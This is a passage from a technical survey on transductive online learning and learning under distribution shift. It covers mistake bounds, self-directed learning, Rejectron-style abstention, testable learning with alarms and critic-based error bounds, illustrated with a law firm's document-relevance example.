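3. A forced mistake leaves at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rules, and any other round leaves at least $1-\varepsilon$. After $n$ inputs and $M$ forced mistakes, at least $\varepsilon^M(1-\varepsilon)^n\,2^D$ rules remain.
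4. If the sequence includes every input on the true rule's path, only that rule fits all the labels, so
$$1 \;\ge\; \varepsilon^M (1-\varepsilon)^n\, 2^D .$$

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/n$, so that the many unforced rounds remove few rules. $M$ is then at least about $D/\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, so a short sequence gives a strong bound. Listing the whole tree takes $2^D - 1$ inputs, and the bound then guarantees only about one mistake.

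Chase and colleagues keep the sequence short by including only inputs that could come up in the game. Take $D = 10{,}000$ and suppose a learner makes at most $\sqrt D/10 = 10$ mistakes. The adversary's answers depend on the learner only at forced mistakes, so the possible games branch at most ten times. This gives at most $2^{11}-1 = 2{,}047$ stretches between branchings, each with at most 10,000 inputs, for a total of about 20 million. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-50}$, the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is almost exactly 1, so the inequality becomes $1 \ge 2^{10{,}000 - 50M}$ and $M$ is at least 200. This contradicts the assumption of at most 10 mistakes, so the adversary can force every learner to make more than ten.

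Chase and colleagues also prove that if an adversary can force $M$ mistakes on some sequence, it can do so on a sequence of at most $2^M - 1$ inputs. Forcing ten mistakes therefore takes at most 1,023 inputs, rather than 20 million. The full $2^M - 1$ inputs can be necessary, as with the 511 scores that force nine mistakes.

#### A class that reaches the bound

How many mistakes a learner makes in acquiring a piece of information can depend on how it is encoded. A number from 0 to 63 can be written as six binary digits, and an adversary can make a learner guess all six wrong. The number can also be written as a row of 64 digits with a single 1 in the matching position. A learner that always guesses 0 on this row makes one mistake and ends up with the same information.

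Chase and colleagues build this idea into a tree. Each rule must have the labels that shattering requires on its own path. Everywhere else, its labels are random and equal 1 with probability only $2^{-k}$. A learner who guesses 0 away from the path is usually right, and each label there eliminates a few more rules.

The best $k$ balances two cases. If 1s are common, the adversary can force about $D/(2k)$ mistakes on inputs at the bottom of the tree. If they are rare, it can force about $k/2$ on the path through the top levels, before the learner has learned much from the other labels. For $D = 10{,}000$, these counts are 500 and 5 when $k = 10$, 5 and 500 when $k = 1{,}000$, and 50 each when $k = \sqrt D = 100$.

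The proof that order $\sqrt D$ mistakes are enough must handle inputs in any order, so the learner may not know which inputs are on the path. It therefore runs many copies of a strategy under different assumptions and takes a weighted vote. The construction uses $2^D - 1$ inputs, and it is an open question whether an efficient learner can achieve the bound.

#### Knowing the sequence or only fixing it

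When the sequence is known in advance, the learner can prepare, and the adversary can no longer choose the next input in response to the last answer. Chase and colleagues separate these two effects with an adversary that must fix the sequence at the start but reveals it one input at a time. This restriction on the adversary gives the learner essentially no help. The adversary can play the ordinary game against a copy of a deterministic learner, write down the inputs and labels, and then use the same list against the learner itself, which makes the same $D$ mistakes. Against a randomised learner, the adversary picks a random path down the tree, and the learner makes $D/2$ mistakes on average. With 1,000 scores chosen this way, the learner makes at least 500 mistakes on average if it can't see them in advance and at most 9 if it can, so the gain comes from the learner knowing the sequence.

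Imperfect knowledge of future inputs can also help. Vinod Raman and Ambuj Tewari design a learner that uses predictions of those inputs. Its guarantee is never worse than the worst-case guarantee, and it improves as the predictions do. If future inputs are always easy to predict, online learning can be as easy as transductive online learning.

### Who chooses the order?

The adversary's order matters a lot for thresholds. If the 1,000 documents arrive from the lowest score to the highest, the learner can predict "irrelevant" through the first relevant document and "relevant" after it, making one mistake instead of nine. For a range of scores, it makes two mistakes with the same order. In *self-directed learning*, the learner chooses which input to label next and can base that choice on earlier labels. The law firm's program could do this by choosing the document that the lawyer reads next.

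Self-directed learning can avoid more mistakes when there are more dimensions. Suppose the archive has one document for every combination of two word counts from 0 to 99, and the relevant documents form an upright rectangle. The learner goes through the documents in order of the first count, then the second, and predicts "irrelevant" each time. The first relevant document it meets is the rectangle's lower left corner. It then starts from the other end, where the first relevant document is the upper right corner. After these two mistakes, it knows the whole rectangle. The same method works for any number $k$ of word counts. If an adversary chooses the order instead, it can force on the order of $k\log N$ mistakes on a grid with $N$ values per count.

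Goldman and Sloan (1994), in *The Power of Self-Directed Learning*, proved tight bounds for rectangles on such grids and for several classes of logical formulas. They also showed that, in general, neither the VC dimension nor the number of mistakes a self-directed learner must make in the worst case bounds the other. Ben-David and Eiron (1998), in *Self-Directed Learning and Its Relation to the VC-Dimension*, confirmed that the two have no general relation. For a rectangle on the full grid, the worst-case number of mistakes is 2 and the VC dimension is 4.

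The rectangle strategy needs a complete grid, because if some combinations are missing, the first relevant document may not be a corner. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (Devulapalli and Hanneke, 2024) therefore counts mistakes on the worst finite set of inputs, and gives a dimension that equals this number exactly for every class. The number is at least the VC dimension, because an adversary can choose that many points that the class can label in every way. For half-spaces in $d$ dimensions, the number of mistakes needed grows as $d\log n$ when the points come in the worst order or a random one. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) shows that a learner that picks its own order can make fewer mistakes.

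These counts measure corrections, not the lawyer's time, since the lawyer still reads every document. In a variant called apple tasting, the learner sees the correct label only when it predicts "relevant", as it would if the lawyer read only the documents the program flagged. With thresholds, a self-directed learner can start from the highest score and predict "relevant" until it is wrong. It makes one mistake, and the lawyer reads the relevant documents and one other. Other classes can be harder, and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) notes that every lower bound for learners that see all the labels also holds for apple tasting.

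### What the learner has to compute

Halving is simple for thresholds, but for upright rectangles the list of labellings can be far longer. Littlestone's learner needs the Littlestone dimension of the remaining rules at every step, which is intractable even to approximate. In *From Batch to Transductive Online Learning*, Kakade and Kalai (2005) use the unlabelled future inputs to convert an efficient learner for independent examples into an efficient online learner. The same classes are therefore properly and efficiently learnable in both models.

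Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, count how often a learner must call a routine that fits rules to data. The learner does not know the class of rules. It can only submit labelled examples to the routine, which returns a rule from the class that fits them or reports that none does. In the ordinary online game, no finite number of calls lets this learner avoid making on the order of $2^D$ mistakes, whereas a learner that knows the class makes only $D$.

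A learner that knows the sequence of $T$ inputs in advance can do as well as if it had known the class from the start, even if its only access to the class is a routine that answers whether some rule fits a given labelling. The learner builds the list of possible labellings one document at a time, asking whether each partial labelling still fits after adding a 0 and after adding a 1. This takes about a million calls for thresholds and 1,000 documents, and on the order of $T^{d+1}$ calls in general. If the learner makes at most $T/20$ calls, some problems force it to make at least $T/20$ mistakes.

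A routine that returns a whole rule can be much more useful. Suppose the relevant documents are those at the start of some ranking that the learner doesn't know. A randomised learner picks two undecided documents and asks for a rule that calls one relevant and the other irrelevant. With constant probability, the rule puts at least a third of the undecided documents on each side. The learner then predicts with that rule until its first mistake, which settles the labels of at least a third of the undecided documents. So the learner makes only order $\log T$ calls and order $\log T$ mistakes.

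Attias and colleagues asked whether randomisation is necessary for such savings. Li (2026), in *An Exponential Deterministic–Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds*, shows that the answer depends on the routine. If the routine always returns the rule that marks the fewest documents as relevant, a deterministic learner's mistakes and calls add up to at least $T-1$ in the worst case. For 1,000 documents, guaranteeing at most 9 mistakes then requires at least 990 calls, because the adversary can rearrange the unknown part of the ranking so that each call settles at most one document. If the routine instead returns the middle rule among those that fit, a deterministic learner needs at most 10 calls and makes at most 10 mistakes. The randomised learner does well with either routine.

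### Unlimited labels

Halving fails when there are infinitely many possible labels, because even one input can have infinitely many labellings. Such a problem can still be easy. For example, if all documents have the same unknown number as their label, one mistake reveals it. In *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, Hanneke, Raman and colleagues (2024) show that the three growth rates still hold, with new dimensions in place of the old ones. Linear growth occurs exactly when the class shatters arbitrarily deep trees in which all nodes at the same level hold the same input.

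The DS dimension gives the $d_{DS}/n$ error in the hidden-label model, but it does not determine how many mistakes a learner makes when it sees the sequence of test points in advance. Suppose each document's label is the previous document's label followed by a 0 or a 1. The DS dimension is 1. If one label is hidden at random, any later label reveals it, so the learner can be wrong only when the last label is hidden. But if the documents arrive in order, the learner has to guess a new digit each time, and the adversary can make all $n$ guesses wrong. If they arrive in reverse order, the first label reveals all the others, so the learner makes at most one mistake.

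These bounds have to hold for all sequences of a given length. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, instead fix an infinite sequence and ask how the number of mistakes on it grows. For example, with the original thresholds on the number of mentions of *pension*, no constant bounds the mistakes on every sequence, because the counts can be arbitrarily large. But a learner can predict "irrelevant" until the first relevant document arrives. If that document has 64 mentions, the cut-off is at most 64, and halving makes at most six more mistakes, however many documents follow.

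Hanneke and Wang find that the number of mistakes on a sequence is again constant, of order $\log T$ or linear. The rate depends on whether the class has certain infinite trees that are *indifferent*. An adversary that announces its sequence in advance has to include inputs from branches that the game will never reach, and the labels of those inputs could reveal the path. In an indifferent tree they do not, because all the rules below a node agree on every input listed before it. With two labels, a class with an infinite shattered tree also has an indifferent one, but this can fail with unlimited labels. For example, if every label includes the name of the rule, one mistake is enough to identify the rule, however deep the trees are. Hanneke and Wang also extend their criterion for learnability to learners that know the random process that generates the inputs but not the inputs themselves.

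## What can unlabelled test inputs guarantee when the test data come from a different source?

Apart from the online mistake bounds, every guarantee so far needs a random split or independent draws from one source, so it no longer applies if the lawyer labels only the oldest documents. A hospital has the same problem if it trains a program on old scans and uses it on new ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program trained on lung scans made before 2019, which showed no signs of COVID-19.

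In the earlier example, documents have scores between 0 and 1 and the cut-off for relevance is unknown. The lawyer has labelled the oldest 100 documents, which all score 0.5 or less and are all irrelevant. Of the 900 newer documents, 450 score above 0.5. The rule "nothing is relevant" fits every label. After a random split, the exact count would limit it to 28 test errors. With this split by age, it makes 450 errors if the cut-off is just above 0.5, and none if the cut-off is higher than every score. However a learner labels those 450 documents, at least 225 of its labels are wrong under one of these two cut-offs.

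The lawyer's labels determine the answer for every document that scores no higher than the highest-scoring labelled one. A learner that sees the test inputs can count the remaining documents, so it can warn the firm that up to half of its answers may be wrong. This warning is valid only if the cut-off is the same for old and new documents. The assumption that the inputs come from different sources but one rule labels them all is called *covariate shift*.

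### Rejecting points

A learner that refuses to label any document whose label the training data don't determine can be far too cautious. Suppose the class contains every rule that calls at most one document relevant, and the lawyer has found no relevant documents so far. Any unread document could be the relevant one, so the learner would refuse to label all of them, even though calling them all irrelevant would make at most one error.

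Goldwasser and co-authors instead ask how many test labels could change under a competing rule. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes $n$ labelled training points and $n$ test inputs.

1. Fit a rule $h$ to the training labels with ERM.
2. Search the class for a rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on the training points and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test points as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test points, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
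4. Otherwise stop, and label the remaining points with $h$.

In the example with scores, $h$ might classify every document as irrelevant. A rival with its cut-off just above 0.5 disagrees with $h$ on half of the test points, so the algorithm rejects those and labels the rest. If the old and new documents had come from one source in equal numbers, on average only about one new document would score above the highest-scoring labelled one, and the algorithm would label it too.

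The errors are few because the true rule is itself a possible rival. It agrees with $h$ on the training points, so when the algorithm stops, the two can disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the unrejected test points. Needless rejections are also few, because the algorithm never rejects a training point, and a region defined by a few rules from the class is unlikely to contain many points from the training source but none of the training points.

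The guarantee allows for an adversary. Draw $n$ ordinary points from the training source, and let someone who knows the training data, $h$ and the algorithm replace any number of them with other inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test points that the learner labels wrongly and the share of the original $n$ points that it would reject are both at most

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n},$$

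provided that the algorithm runs with $\varepsilon = \varepsilon^*$ and some rule in the class labels every point correctly. For thresholds at 95% confidence, this is 5.4% with 10,000 points in each set and 43% with 100. The share of the actual test set that the learner rejects can be larger, by up to the share of replaced points. If every new document is unlike the old ones, the learner may reject them all.

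The learner needs to see the test inputs before it decides what to reject. Otherwise, an adversary who finds one document that $h$ mislabels can fill the test set with copies of it, and the learner cannot notice the cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack on handwritten letters, and also mixed capitals into the test set of a classifier trained on lower-case letters. A variant of their algorithm that ignores the training labels kept its accuracy high and rejected mostly the planted letters and the capitals.

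They also proved that no learner can guarantee a better order than $\sqrt{d/n}$ for errors and needless rejections combined, although ordinary learning achieves about $d/n$. When labels are imperfect and the best rule has an error of $\eta$ on both sources, no learner can guarantee less than order $\sqrt\eta$ errors and rejections, which is on the order of 10% for $\eta = 1\%$.

### A price for each abstention

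A different way of counting restores the faster rate. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge the learner 1 for a wrong label and a fixed smaller amount $\alpha$ for each abstention. The learner picks its probability of abstaining on each test point to minimise its cost under the worst rule that fits the training labels. It can compute that worst case because it depends only on the training data and the test inputs. Against the same adversary, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average cost per test point is at most

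$$\alpha \cdot (\text{share of points replaced}) + \frac{2d\log_2(2n) + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n} .$$

For thresholds on 10,000 points, the second term is 0.33%. If the adversary replaces a tenth of the points and an abstention counts a tenth as much as an error, the whole bound is 1.33%. A learner that knew which points the adversary had replaced would have almost the same guarantee.

### What the search costs

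Rejectron calls an ERM routine once for each search. Every rejection removes more than $\varepsilon$ of the test set, so with $\varepsilon = 5.4\%$ there are at most 18 rounds of rejection. The routine receives $n+1$ copies of each training point, labelled as $h$ labels it, and one copy of each remaining test point, with the opposite label to the one $h$ gives it. Usually no rule fits all of these labels, so the routine has to find the rule that makes the fewest errors, which is NP-hard even for rules such as "relevant if at least one of these words occurs".

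Slice-and-Dice, the algorithm in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021), requires only a *reliable* learner, one that copes with noise on one side while keeping false positives close to zero. The algorithm fits a rule, then handles the inputs the rule labels relevant separately from those it labels irrelevant. Among the inputs labelled irrelevant, the training points really are irrelevant and the misclassified test points are relevant, so the true rule separates the two groups. The algorithm therefore looks for rules in the class that pick out test points but almost no training points, rejects the points they pick out, and repeats.

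The division into two parts matters. Suppose the class contains the lines through the origin in the plane, each labelling one side relevant. The training points are $u$ and $-u$, and the test set adds $v$ and $-v$, whose labels are unknown. No line in the class has $\pm u$ on one side and $\pm v$ on the other, but a line can separate $u$ from $-u$ and $v$ from $-v$.

Kalai and Kanade also show that any learner with Rejectron's kind of guarantee yields a reliable learner, so the requirement of a reliable learner cannot be weakened further. This requirement is still demanding, because reliably learning rules such as "relevant if all of these words occur" would solve a long-standing open problem, the efficient PAC learning of *DNF formulas*, which are lists of such rules joined by "or".

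Faster algorithms need assumptions about the training inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) considers documents described by $p$ yes-or-no features, with training inputs uniform over all combinations. For DNF formulas of size $s$, its algorithm takes time $p^{O(\log^2 s)}$, while the best earlier algorithm took about $p^{\sqrt s}$. After fitting a rule, the algorithm searches for polynomials of the features that are much larger, on average, over test points with a given predicted label than over training points with the same predicted label. It rejects the inputs where such a polynomial is large, and repeats.

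Their error bound also shows how noise weakens the guarantee. Let $f$ be the rule in the class with the smallest sum of training and test error. If the learner may reject a share $\eta$ of ordinary points, its errors on the test points it accepts are at most $f$'s test error, plus $1/\eta$ times the sum of $f$'s training error and the lowest training error in the class, plus $\varepsilon$. If all three error rates are 0.1% and $\eta$ is 5%, the bound is 4.1% plus $\varepsilon$.

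*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention from labelling to imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The program can abstain by handing control back to the expert when conditions change.

### Certify the test set or raise an alarm

Some users would rather have a single decision about all the documents than a list of rejected ones. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a learner that takes test inputs from any source and either outputs a rule or raises an alarm. If it outputs a rule, the rule's error on the test source must be at most $\varepsilon$. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must output a rule. Each requirement must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$.

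The test is simple when documents have scores. Suppose the labelled documents now cover the whole range, with the highest irrelevant one at 0.40 and the lowest relevant one at 0.41. Every cut-off that fits them lies between those scores, so the learner counts the new documents in that gap. If 9 of the 900 new documents fall there, its error on them is at most 1%, but if 300 do, it raises the alarm.

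With many features, the set of inputs on which the fitting rules disagree is harder to handle. Klivans and co-authors study *halfspaces*, which call a document relevant if a weighted sum of its $p$ features exceeds a cut-off, and assume Gaussian training inputs. Their algorithm takes time $p^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ when some halfspace labels everything correctly. If both labels are reasonably common, it estimates the weights very precisely and then checks that few test points lie where the remaining candidates disagree. If nearly every label is the same, it cannot estimate the weights, so it compares the averages of products of a few features in the test set with the values expected under the Gaussian. If they match, the rare label must also be rare in the test set, and the learner can give every document the common label.

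For other classes, such as the class of all convex regions, certifying the error takes far more time than learning. Ordinary PAC learning of convex regions with Gaussian inputs takes time about $2^{\sqrt p}$ at a fixed accuracy, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner that also certifies its error needs time $2^{\Omega(p)}$. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the positive results to some neural networks.

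The learner may raise an alarm even when the rule would do well. It must accept when the two sources are identical but need not accept otherwise, so a harmless change in the documents may set off the alarm. Chandrasekaran and co-authors study a stricter version, in which the learner must also accept sources that are merely close.

The alarm may look like an easier task than choosing which points to reject, since it involves a single decision. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that the two are equally hard when the training inputs may have any distribution. A learner that raises an alarm has told the two sources apart, and from it they extract a test that guesses the source of a single point slightly better than chance. Using such tests repeatedly, they divide the inputs into regions of three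 kinds:

- where the learner is willing to output a rule, which the new learner uses;
- where nearly all the points come from the test source, which it rejects;
- where nearly all the points come from the training source, so that errors there hardly affect the test set.

It follows that certifying halfspaces without assumptions on the training inputs is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas. The learner can avoid this difficulty if, before seeing the test set, it can request the label of any point it chooses. Klivans, Patel and co-authors give an efficient algorithm for halfspaces in that case, with no assumption about either source. In the law firm example, the lawyer would have to label invented documents as well as real ones.

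### When the labels change

No check on the inputs can detect a change in the labelling rule. If the new documents concern a different contract, a letter that was irrelevant before may now be relevant, and its text is the same. The theory measures this with the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule achieves,

$$\lambda = \min_{f \in H}\big(\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f) + \mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f)\big),$$

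where both errors are averages over the source. The classical bound on a rule's test error is its training error, plus $\lambda$, plus a *discrepancy*, the most by which any rule in the class disagrees with it more often on test inputs than on training inputs. The firm can estimate the first and third terms, but it would need test labels to estimate $\lambda$.

For noisy labels, the standard guarantee of a learner with an alarm is $\lambda$ plus the lowest training error in the class, plus $\varepsilon$. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of both sources and the sources are the same, this allows 15% error. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the training error term. The learner looks for a rule $h$ such that every $f$ in the class disagrees with $h$ on the test inputs at most about as often as $f$ disagrees with the training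 labels. It can check this condition without any test labels. Now let $f$ be the rule whose training and test errors sum to $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a test point, either $h$ disagrees with $f$ or $f$ is wrong, so the test error of $h$ is at most about $\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f) + \mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f) = \lambda$, which is 10% in the example.

Stavropoulos also proves that, under this criterion, algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages need time $p^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$ to learn halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs. The known algorithm takes time about $p^{1/\varepsilon^2}$.

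### Bounding the error of a trained network

These algorithms do not apply to a large neural network that someone has already trained. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from an identity. A model's test error is its training-source error plus the amount by which it disagrees with the true rule more often on the test source than on the training source. The true rule is unknown, so they train a *critic* to agree with the model on the training source and disagree with it on the test inputs as much as possible. With $n_S$ labelled points that the model did not train on and $n_T$ test inputs, the bound on the model's test error is

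$$\text{its error on the labelled points} + \hat\Delta + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the critic's disagreement on the test inputs minus its disagreement on the labelled points. At $\delta = 1\%$, the last term is 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 points in each set, and at least 18 with 68 test inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in their experiments.

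The bound assumes that the true rule's excess disagreement with the model is no greater than the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They argue that nobody chose the true rule to make the model look bad, so a critic trained to do so should usually have greater excess disagreement. The cut-off example is consistent with this argument, since a critic with its cut-off at 0.5 disagrees with "nothing is relevant" on half of the new documents, and no true cut-off can make the model wrong on more than half.

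The evidence is therefore experimental. Rosenfeld and Garg used 11 image benchmarks, including satellite and medical images, with shifts such as image corruption and new categories of object. They trained networks on the source data alone or with one of four methods that adapt to unlabelled test images. The critics were linear functions of the network's internal features or of its *logits*, its final scores for each class. A bound is valid if the true error does not exceed it. *Domain-adversarial* methods, which train the features so that the two sources cannot be told apart, have a separate column.

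| Method | Average distance from true accuracy (points) | Valid | Valid, domain-adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Overlap-aware critic on logits | 11.9 | 93.4% | 73.3% |

The distances are for networks trained without domain-adversarial training. The confidence methods estimate accuracy rather than bound it, so they are closer to the true accuracy on average but usually too optimistic. The drop to 75% occurs because, when the features of the two sources look alike, a critic can't agree with the model on one source and disagree on the other, even if the model is doing badly.

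The last row comes from Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*. Where the two sources overlap, the original critic has to agree with the model on training inputs and disagree with it on similar test inputs, which makes it too pessimistic. Mishra and Liu train a classifier to recognise test inputs and give less weight to disagreement on those that look like training inputs. In their rerun of the original method on logits, the average distance was 15.3 points and 98.9% of the bounds were valid, so the *ODD* bound is tighter but fails more often.

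A critic that falls short of the maximum disagreement gives a bound that is too optimistic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, show that with more than two classes this can happen even with unlimited data, because the smooth loss functions used to train critics can have the wrong optimum. Their corrected loss found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. It also gave more reliable bounds, but with either loss the bounds failed more often than the guarantee allows when $\delta$ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had not found these excess failures, though their check left out domain-adversarial networks.

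Critics can also be used to detect harmful shifts. In a test on heart-disease data with five classes, a detector flagged a harmful shift if the critic disagreed with the model unusually often. With ten test patients, its auROC was 0.82 with an older loss and 0.91 with the corrected one. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that such methods usually need the training data after the model is deployed, which is a practical obstacle.

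### Weighting the training points

The test inputs can also change how much each training point counts. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on a training point by the ratio of its probability under the test source to its probability under the training source. Suppose 80% of the old documents are letters and 20% are emails, and the proportions are reversed in the new pile. Letters get weight $1/4$ and emails get weight 4. If a rule mislabels 2% of letters and 10% of emails in both piles, its average error on the old documents is 3.6%. The weighted average is 8.4%, which is its error on the new pile. The firm needs only the unlabelled documents to work out the weights.

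Weighting makes the estimate noisier because a few heavily weighted points dominate it. With 100 old documents, the weighted average depends mainly on about 20 emails and varies roughly as much as a plain average over 31 documents.

Weighting fails when the sources don't overlap. If the new pile contains text messages and the old one has none, the ratio for text messages is infinite and there are no old examples to weight. The same is true of the 450 documents with scores above 0.5. If the ratio is never more than $k$, a rule's error on the new source is at most $k$ times its error on the old one, so with $k = 4$ an error of 1% becomes at most 4%. Under the same condition, the expected loss of Kalai and Kanade's abstaining learner is at most $2dk\log_2(3n)/n$, with no separate term for the difference between the sources.

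Between these cases, the ratio can be finite everywhere but have no upper limit, as with two bell curves of the same width and different centres. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much earlier theory assumed either a bounded ratio or an unbounded one that the learner knows exactly. It develops weighting with estimates of unbounded ratios. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) finds that such estimates can be optimal up to logarithmic factors, and that the error on the new source depends on how often very large ratios occur. In its simulations, a model trained on the old data without weights sometimes did better than a weighted one, even one that used the true ratio.
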